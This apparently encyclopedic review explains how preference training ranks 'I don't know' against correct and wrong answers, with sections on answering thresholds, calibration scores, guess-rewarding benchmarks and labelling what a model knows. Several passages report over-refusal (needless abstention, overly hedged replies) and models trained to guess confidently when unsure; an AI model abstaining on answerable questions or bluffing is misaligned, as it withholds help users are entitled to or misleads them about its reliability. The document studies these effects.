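# Abstention in preference training: ranking "I don't know", and the effects on calibration, over-refusal and hallucination

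## How preference training works and what counts as abstention

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant through several rounds of further training. One of these is usually preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which is better. Abstention is a response that declines to answer because the model does not know the answer or because the question has none. The plainest form is "I don't know". When one response in a pair is an abstention, someone has to decide whether to rank it above the other. That decision affects how often the finished model hallucinates (gives a false answer as if it were true), how well its confidence tracks its accuracy, and how many questions it declines that it could have answered.

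### From imitation to comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual training sequence and introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of each token in the written response, given the tokens before it. It can teach a model to write "I don't know" if some of the demonstrations do so. But a demonstration isn't compared with other responses, so it carries no information about whether a correct answer would have been even better than "I don't know", or a wrong one worse.

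Comparisons supply that. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine breaks down into 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to treat a preference as a matter of probability. The standard way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and makes the chance that one response beats another a logistic function of the difference:

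$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities. The reward for "I don't know" is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same question. If the data never compare it with a correct answer, for example, its position relative to correct answers is a guess.

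### Reward models and PPO

A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a token. Developers fit it to the pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\phi$ the reward model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

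$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The KL divergence measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, training would push the model toward text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

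The usual algorithm for this has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It computes an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The expectation comes from a separate value model, typically about as large as the language model. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers the rest, and removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round.

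### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the goal above has a known best solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can afford to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

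$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is positive if training has made response $y$ more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

Consider a pair that ranks an abstention above a wrong answer, with $\beta = 0.1$. When training starts, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training makes the abstention ten times more likely and the wrong answer ten times less likely, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46$ and the loss falls to 0.49. The pair's effect on the weights also shrinks, from 0.50 to 0.39 of its maximum, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

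No term in this loss depends on whether a response is true, so whoever builds the preference pairs has to make all of the factual judgements. If the pairs rank "I don't know" above an answer to a question that the model gets right nine times in ten, DPO will train the model to abstain there just as readily as on a question it gets wrong.

### GRPO in outline

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the reinforcement learning and drops PPO's value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

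$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO needs many samples per prompt because the advantage is entirely relative. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per prompt.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. On a hard question, the model produces one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The abstention's advantage is +0.30, so it becomes more likely. On an easy question, with three correct answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −1.73, so it becomes less likely. The answers in the group thus indicate whether the model can answer the question. But GRPO can't reinforce abstention if the group contains no abstentions.

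### Abstentions and their neighbours

A model abstains if it replies "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Mauritania. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is a hedge, which still contains an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. "Nouakchott, 80% sure" is an answer with stated confidence. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request that it treats as harmful, even though it may well have the information.

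Papers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts safety refusals as abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes them but counts replies that express uncertainty or caveats instead of answering directly. Abstention rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Stated confidence needs careful interpretation because a model can report doubt and still answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and let them abstain for zero points. With a ten-point penalty and one point for a correct answer, answering has a positive expected score only above 91% confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated 67% confidence on average, but across penalties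 of ten points or more, its choice to answer or abstain agreed with its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Training a model to state its confidence is separate from training it to decide when to abstain, a distinction that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also draws between earlier methods.

### Unanswerable, or merely unknown to this model

Nobody can answer a question that leaves out necessary information, rests on a false premise, or concerns something still unknown. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The SelfAware dataset, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), contains 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. For unanswerable questions, the right label is largely the same whichever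 model is being trained.

Other questions have an answer that a particular model lacks. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines both cases formally. Knowledge is unknown to a model if no phrasing of the question raises the probability of the right answer above a threshold, and unknown to everyone if no valid question-answer pair exists. The survey adds a middle case, knowledge that a model produces under one phrasing but not another. The label "should abstain" therefore depends on the model, the wording and the threshold, and it can become outdated as training changes the model.

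The distinction resembles an older one in statistics between uncertainty in the question itself and uncertainty from missing knowledge. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends abstention for ambiguous questions and retrieval or more training for missing knowledge. That is sensible when those remedies are available, but a model that lacks the knowledge and has no search tool still has to reply to the user, and "I don't know" is then the honest reply.

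### Counting right, wrong and abstained

Every response to a factual question is correct, wrong or an abstention, and most measures in this field come from counting these three outcomes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. After abstention training, it gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 45.

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | correct / all | 50% | 40% |
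| Wrong share (hallucination rate) | wrong / all | 50% | 15% |
| Abstained share | abstained / all | 0% | 45% |
| Coverage | (correct + wrong) / all | 100% | 55% |
| Precision on attempted questions | correct / (correct + wrong) | 50% | 73% |

Precision is cheap on its own. A model that answers only its single surest question and gets it right scores 100%, at 1% coverage. (Wen and colleagues call this measure reliable accuracy, and use "abstention precision" for something else, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.)

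Over-refusal means declining a question the model could have answered correctly, or declining a harmless request. It cannot be calculated from the table, because it depends on which questions the model could have answered. If 10 of the 45 abstentions fell on the 50 questions the model used to get right, over-refusal is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Wen and colleagues define an over-conservativeness score as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, so the score depends on what "answerable" means. If it means that people know the answer, all 100 questions qualify and the same model scores 45%.

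### Calibration and its two usual scores

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between confidence expressed through token probabilities, through a number the model states, and through behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

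Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

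Suppose two models each get six of ten questions right. Model A gives 90% confidence on five answers, all correct, and 20% on the other five, of which one is correct. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$ and its Brier score is 0.085. Model B gives 60% confidence on every answer. Its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Its Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than Model A's. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. ECE's failure to penalize constant confidence is a serious weakness for measuring abstention, since a model has to tell its good answers from its bad ones to abstain on the right questions.

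Abstentions also make calibration harder to measure. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of four-choice questions, scores a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are. Abstention training is meant to teach models to refuse hard questions, so a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on the questions they still attempt may reflect an easier set of questions.

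### Why ordinary preference data seldom favours an abstention

One reason is that the standard DPO procedure samples both responses in a pair from the starting model, so if that model rarely abstains, few pairs include an abstention.

Reward models can also be biased against expressions of uncertainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched the datasets used to train a public reward model and found hedging phrases in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. The gap was small, but the reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested that model and four newer ones, and all five scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

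This evidence is about hedges and may not apply to outright abstention. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal did little to separate chosen from rejected responses in human preference data. The bias is not inevitable, either. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to reward epistemic humility and later suspected that this had made the model hedge too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict accurately.

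Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not encourage abstention either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) observes that the standard reward scores an abstention no higher than a wrong answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented model series, and found that the stage using such rewards made abstention worse.

A trainer who wants abstentions therefore has to train for them deliberately. The trainer must decide how "I don't know" ranks against correct and wrong answers, and how often a model must get a question right before it counts as known. The trainer must also choose which response to compare with the abstention, and whether to train on fixed pairs or use reinforcement learning with a reward. Nearly every such scheme loses some correct answers, so the trainer also has to decide how many to give up for each hallucination avoided.

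## Whether "I don't know" should rank between a right and a wrong answer

The obvious place for an abstention is the middle. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, wrote that order down as a training goal for Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model from Meta:

$$s(x, y_c) > s(x, y_r) > s(x, y_w)$$

Here $s$ scores a response to the prompt $x$, $y_c$ is a correct answer, $y_r$ an abstention and $y_w$ a wrong answer. They argue that a correct answer helps the user, a wrong one harms the user and makes later answers harder to trust, and an abstention leaves the user roughly where they were. Helpfulness labels only separate helpful responses from unhelpful ones, so "I don't know" is in the same class as a wrong answer, and guessing is scored no worse than abstaining.

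### The answering threshold

Ranking "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer doesn't determine when a model should answer. If the model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, whether it should answer depends on how much better a right answer is than abstaining and how much worse a wrong one is.

Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $-L$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is more than $a$ when

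$$p > \frac{a + L}{1 + L}$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold.

| Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Every row uses Xu and colleagues' order. With a penalty of 1 for an error and no reward for abstaining, the model should answer the 60% question. If abstaining earns 0.5 instead, it should decline. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining and a penalty of 1 for an error give the same threshold as a reward of 0 and a penalty of 3, because the second set of rewards is the first one shifted and scaled. GRPO therefore computes identical advantages from both.

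The threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when $-L < a < 1$, that is, when abstention scores between a wrong answer and a correct one. A model should always answer if abstention scores below a wrong answer, and never answer if abstention scores above a correct one. Selective answering is therefore worthwhile only when abstention ranks in the middle, and the values of $a$ and $L$ determine how selective the model should be.

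This rule predates language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. Under what is now known as Chow's rule, the system rejects an input if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which is determined by how bad an error is relative to a rejection. The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tested the idea on remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed different thresholds for different classes. Similarly, if a language model were overconfident about dates but not about capital cities, a single confidence threshold would let through too many wrong dates.

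Preference pairs make it harder to set the confidence threshold for answering, because each pair records which answer is better but not by how much. In a talk reported by The Decoder, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this as an obstacle to reducing hallucination. He argued that a reward model fitted to rankings gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another, and that a model needs this signal to learn when to express uncertainty. This slightly overstates the problem, because under the Bradley-Terry model the size of the gap comes from how often raters disagree. If raters prefer a correct answer to an abstention 73% of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the fitted gaps are about 1 and 3, and the threshold is 3/(1+3), or 75%. But how often raters disagree is a poor measure of how much harm an error does. And if a program labels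 the pairs by a fixed rule, there is no disagreement. The loss then keeps falling as the gaps widen, so their final size depends on details such as when training stops.

The choice of threshold can also decide which model looks best. Xu and colleagues grade models with a reliability score, $\alpha \times \text{truthfulness} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{accuracy}$, where truthfulness is the share of questions that the model doesn't get wrong. This works out to 1 point for a correct answer, $\alpha$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so $\alpha$ is the answering threshold. They report these results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (the abstained and wrong shares follow from their accuracy and truthfulness figures):

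| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Best of the three when $\alpha$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 24.6% | 1.6% | 73.8% | below 0.19 |
| After abstention training | 17.0% | 42.6% | 40.4% | 0.19 to 0.58 |
| Cautious system prompt | 10.4% | 53.9% | 35.7% | above 0.58 |

Their headline score sets $\alpha$ to each model's own coverage, so it holds the three to different thresholds. On this score, the trained model beats the cautious prompt by 41.5 to 35.2. If $\alpha$ is set to the trained model's coverage, 0.57, for both, the lead shrinks to about a tenth of a point. The choice between a trained model and a cautious prompt therefore depends on the threshold.

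### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give zero points for both abstentions and wrong answers. With $a = 0$ and $L = 0$ the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this holds whatever a model believes about the right answer. An abstention always earns 0, while at least one possible answer has a positive chance of earning 1. For example, a birthday picked at random is right about once in 365 tries.

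Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, conclude that benchmarks that reward guessing end up shaping models that guess, because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by their benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

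Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini first. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then abstained on only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%. Its abstentions fell by about 62 points, while its correct answers rose by 6 points and its errors by 56, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

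*Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, proposed stating the penalty for mistakes in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is therefore 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The preprint prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the journal version.) Some examinations already work this way, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Without a stated threshold, the scoring scheme determines whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher, and developers have no neutral way to choose a scheme. If the question states the threshold, a single model can do best under every scheme by adjusting how often it abstains.

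The journal version tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. This safeguard cut errors but lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, including a drop from 71% to 61% for Gemini. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

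Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, and little from stating it to the models. The safeguard also raised all four scores when Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty without telling the models. Stating the penalty did help models without the safeguard, because they could then adjust by themselves. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right and followed the threshold rule could not average less than zero. These models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

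None of this measures how much benchmark scoring has contributed to hallucination. The claim that it has contributed rests on a plausible argument about how companies choose models. But the arithmetic applies directly to the standard reinforcement-learning reward on checkable answers, which sets the same zero threshold.

### Cases that strain the order

Ranking is easiest when a question is unanswerable, because no answer can be correct. Then $p$ is zero, and abstention moves from second place to first. But abstentions differ in quality. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, gives an example in which a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The approved reply explains that the label is illegible and asks for the medication's name. The Model Spec marks both a bare "I can't answer that" and a guess of ibuprofen as violations.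 A reward that is the same for every abstention does not train a model to prefer the better reply.

The three-way order can also cause problems on questions the model reliably answers correctly. If the model is right 98 times in 100, a reward with $a = 0$ and $L = 1$ strongly favours answering. But if a trainer samples one of the two wrong responses and pairs it with "I don't know", the order ranks the abstention first, and the pair pushes the model toward abstaining. The order ranks individual responses after they are graded, whereas training has to produce a policy for the question as a whole. Xu and colleagues avoid penalising reliable answers by preferring an abstention to a wrong answer only if every sampled answer was wrong. But then a question the model gets right once in ten tries produces no pair in favour of abstaining, even though abstaining is the better choice with a penalty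 of 1.

The confidence a model should need before answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up what an acronym stands for with misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. If a wrong elevator limit does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only above 99% confidence. But it would answer at 51% if it were trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one. The direction of the error also matters, since overestimating the limit is far more dangerous than underestimating it.

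Partly right answers fit the order worst. Long responses usually mix true and false statements, and *Why language models hallucinate* treats any response with at least one falsehood as an error. If a short biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. With a penalty of 1, the model should then refuse to write the biography, which would be absurd. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to each claim, so that the model leaves out a doubtful birth date and keeps the rest. Training that way requires a grader who can check each claim, which is much more work than matching a short answer to a key.

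Hedged answers need their own ranks. The Model Spec lists five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose they score 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −3. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, hedging scores $p - 0.5$ on average and answering confidently scores $4p - 3$. The model should abstain below 50%, hedge between 50% and 83%, and answer confidently above that. Without the option to hedge, it should abstain up to 75%. Hedging therefore replaces abstention between 50% and 75%, and overconfident answers between 75% and 83%. If a hedged wrong answer scored 0 instead, the lower threshold would drop to zero and the model would never have a reason to abstain.

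OpenAI's own examples don't follow its ranking exactly. When a model fails to solve a hard mathematics problem, the Model Spec treats two replies as having minor issues: an admission, after several attempts, that the model couldn't solve it, and a flawed solution that points out its doubtful assumption. It marks both a confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" as violations. Abstaining without an attempt therefore counts as a failure, at least on a problem where effort might have produced an answer.

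### Ranking any attempt above an abstention

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) rank abstention by whether the question is answerable, rather than always placing it between a right and a wrong answer. They built preference pairs from questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten retrieved passages, and counted a question as answerable if the supporting passage was among them. For answerable questions, they first compared whether each response attempted an answer, so an attempt beat an abstention even if it misstated the law. If the supporting passage was missing, the abstention won, even over an answer that happened to be right.

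This rule sets the threshold at 0 for answerable questions and at 1 for the others. Under this rule, the model should answer only if the evidence is present, regardless of the model's chance of being right.

There is a decent argument for not ranking "I don't know" above a wrong answer when the passages given to the model contain the answer. Declining is then a failure to read, and a penalty for errors might teach the model to give up on difficult passages. A user can also check an attempted answer against the same passages. The label for whether a question is answerable comes from how the researchers assembled the context, so it doesn't depend on which model is being trained or go out of date as that model improves.

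Even when one of the ten passages supports an answer, the legal question may be hard, and a model can fail to find or understand the relevant rule. Franzone and colleagues observe that in law a refusal is often preferable to a confident conclusion without support, which is hard to reconcile with their ranking of a wrong attempt above an abstention. A reward model's accuracy on their benchmark can't show whether that ranking is right, because the same rule produced the benchmark's labels. Letting an attempt outrank an abstention only if the attempt is correct and supported by the passages would be a small change that keeps most of the benefit. For answerable questions, it would restore Xu and colleagues' ranking.

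### A fixed rank, a changing rank, or no abstention at all

The best argument for a fixed middle rank is that a model with good self-knowledge will answer easy questions and decline hard ones under a single set of rewards, because its chance of being right varies from question to question. This answers the objection, sometimes raised, that a fixed rank treats all questions alike. The trainer needs only a grader who can sort responses into correct, wrong and abstained, and doesn't have to estimate the harm that each possible error might do. Users also get a predictable rule, since a model trained to a 75% threshold should be right at least three times in four even on the answers it's least sure of. The drawback is that the same threshold applies however much harm an error would do.

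Varying the rank can fix that if someone supplies the missing information. Franzone and colleagues take it from the retrieved passages. Kalai and colleagues put it in the prompt, which seems the better idea where the stakes are known, because a hospital and a quiz website could then use the same model with different thresholds. But they concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model would then have to infer the stakes from the question, and graders would need to agree on how much harm each error does. Current models also don't seem to follow even a stated threshold reliably unless they have been trained to. The evidence for this is the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, and the finding by Wang and colleagues that GPT-5-mini's choices to answer or abstain often conflicted with its own stated confidence.

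The third option is to drop abstention and have the model always give its best answer with a probability. In principle this is the most informative of the three, since users get a guess where they would otherwise get only "I don't know". If the probabilities are calibrated, each user can apply their own threshold, and someone who only wants a lead to follow up can use a 40% guess.

Using a confidence cut-off to decide when to abstain requires reliable confidence estimates from the model and a suitable cut-off from the reader. Xu and colleagues compared their trained model with several methods that abstain when confidence falls below a cut-off. On arithmetic, the trained model got 31.9% right and 11.9% wrong. The model without this training, when it stated a probability along with its answer, got 16.7% right and 49.8% wrong. Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples did better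 than using stated probabilities, with 37.9% right and 20.1% wrong, but took ten times as much computation. Cut-offs also transferred poorly between tasks. One based on token probabilities and tuned on arithmetic produced almost no abstentions on GSM8K, where 75.1% of answers were wrong. The model tested, Llama 2-Chat 7B, is weak by current standards, so the size of these gaps may not carry over, but a cut-off that works for one kind of question can still fail on another.

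A well-calibrated model can still behave in ways that few users would want. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Some readers will believe its answers despite the stated confidence. *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should not give percentages unless a user or developer asks for them.

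For a general assistant, giving "I don't know" a fixed rank between a right and a wrong answer is the better default, provided that the trainer chooses the threshold for abstaining deliberately and reports it. Probabilities suit users who will act on them, such as a forecaster or a doctor weighing several diagnoses. A model can also combine the two by stating its confidence in the answers it gives and declining to answer when that confidence is too low to be useful.

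## Labelling what the model knows and building the training pairs

A trainer who ranks "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer must still decide which questions should produce a pair in favour of abstaining. That depends on what the particular model knows, which the trainer usually finds out by asking it each question several times and counting the correct answers. The trainer uses the count to label each question known or unknown, and the label determines which responses to pair.

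### Counting correct answers

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) labelled questions this way for Llama-2-7b-chat, using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. The model answered each question ten times, with enough randomness that the answers could differ. A program marked a response correct if it contained the reference answer, a test that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. A question counted as known only if all ten responses were correct. By this rule, 45% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known, compared with 25% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

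Requiring all ten sampled answers to be correct is demanding. If the model has probability $p$ of being right on each try, it passes with probability $p^{10}$. At $p = 0.9$ that is only 35%, and the model needs $p \approx 0.93$ for an even chance of passing. The ten-sample rule therefore sets an answering threshold of roughly 93% confidence for a model that follows these labels, which is the right policy if an error is penalised about 14 times as heavily as a correct answer is rewarded.

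*TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025), a study of reinforcement learning, went to the other extreme. It drew 256 responses per question and counted a question as unknown only if none was correct. A model that is right just 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 256 tries right, so the questions labelled unknown are ones the model almost never answers correctly. But labelling the 87,622 TriviaQA questions that Cheng and colleagues used for training takes about 22 million responses at 256 per question, compared with about 876,000 at ten.

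The strict ten-out-of-ten rule labels many questions unknown even though the model usually answers them correctly. Xu and colleagues tested the same model on the same 11,313 questions, and it got 58.9% right in a single try. If those include the 45% that it gets right every time, then about 14% of all questions are labelled unknown even though the model answered them correctly. This figure is rough because the two teams prompted the model differently, but it suggests how many correct answers a model could lose by learning the labels perfectly.

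### Moving the cut-off

Cheng and colleagues also tried lower cut-offs, down to one correct response in ten. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, so the model imitated a correct answer for known questions and an abstention for unknown ones. As the cut-off rose, more questions counted as unknown, and the trained model abstained more and gave fewer correct answers.

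They also found that a higher cut-off made the model more truthful, but their measure favours strict cut-offs. It counts a response as truthful if it is a correct answer or an abstention on a question labelled unknown. If the test questions are relabelled along with the training questions, raising the cut-off means that some abstentions previously counted as mistakes now count as successes. With a cut-off that no question could meet, a model that always abstained would score 100%. The better-supported finding is that raising the cut-off makes the model more cautious but less helpful.

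The trainer doesn't have to choose a cut-off in advance. Cheng and colleagues combined the datasets from all ten cut-offs, plus one in which every response was an abstention, and labelled each question with a number from 0 to 1 to identify its dataset. After being trained to imitate the responses in this mixture, the model abstained more when the number was low. At each setting, its mix of correct answers and abstentions was comparable to that of a model trained for that cut-off alone. A developer could therefore set the number low for a medical service and high for a quiz.

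### Labels borrowed from another model

Sampling takes a lot of compute, which could be avoided by reusing labels already made for a different model. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7b-chat, again with supervised fine-tuning, on labels made for two other models of about the same size.

| Source of the labels | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
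| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57% | 6.00% | 65.43% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.35% | 3.31% | 78.33% | 85% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.85% | 1.71% | 89.44% | 84% |

Borrowed labels made the model abstain far more but hardly changed its precision. Precision would have risen if the extra abstentions had been on the questions the model was least likely to get right. Instead, with Baichuan's labels, correct answers fell by about 20 points while errors fell by only 4.

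Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels have to come from the model being trained. They are probably right, but both borrowed sets also contained more unknown labels than Llama's own. A larger share of abstentions in the training data makes a model abstain more even if every label is accurate, so the flat precision is better evidence for their conclusion than the fall in correct answers.

### Labelling without an answer key

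Without an answer key, a trainer can't count correct responses but can measure how often the model's answers agree with one another, a technique called self-consistency. Xu and colleagues used it on GSM8K, whose answers they left out of training. They ranked an answer above an abstention if more than about half of the sampled answers agreed, and ranked the abstention higher otherwise.

This method treats a model that makes the same mistake every time as if it knew the answer, so the resulting pair teaches it to prefer the mistake to "I don't know". To see how much harm such errors did, Xu and colleagues built test pairs using the correct answers instead, then checked which response in each pair their reward model scored higher.

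| Pairs added to ordinary helpfulness data | Answer should win | Abstention should win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 27.3% |
| GSM8K pairs based on agreement | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| Arithmetic pairs based on an answer key | 91.6% | 41.6% |
| Both | 70.6% | 64.9% |

On their own, the agreement-based pairs mostly moved the reward model from favouring answers to favouring abstentions. Combining them with calculator-checked arithmetic pairs gave the best overall accuracy on GSM8K, 67.1% compared with 51.6% for helpfulness data alone. Agreement is therefore a usable label if the trainer also has some questions with known answers.

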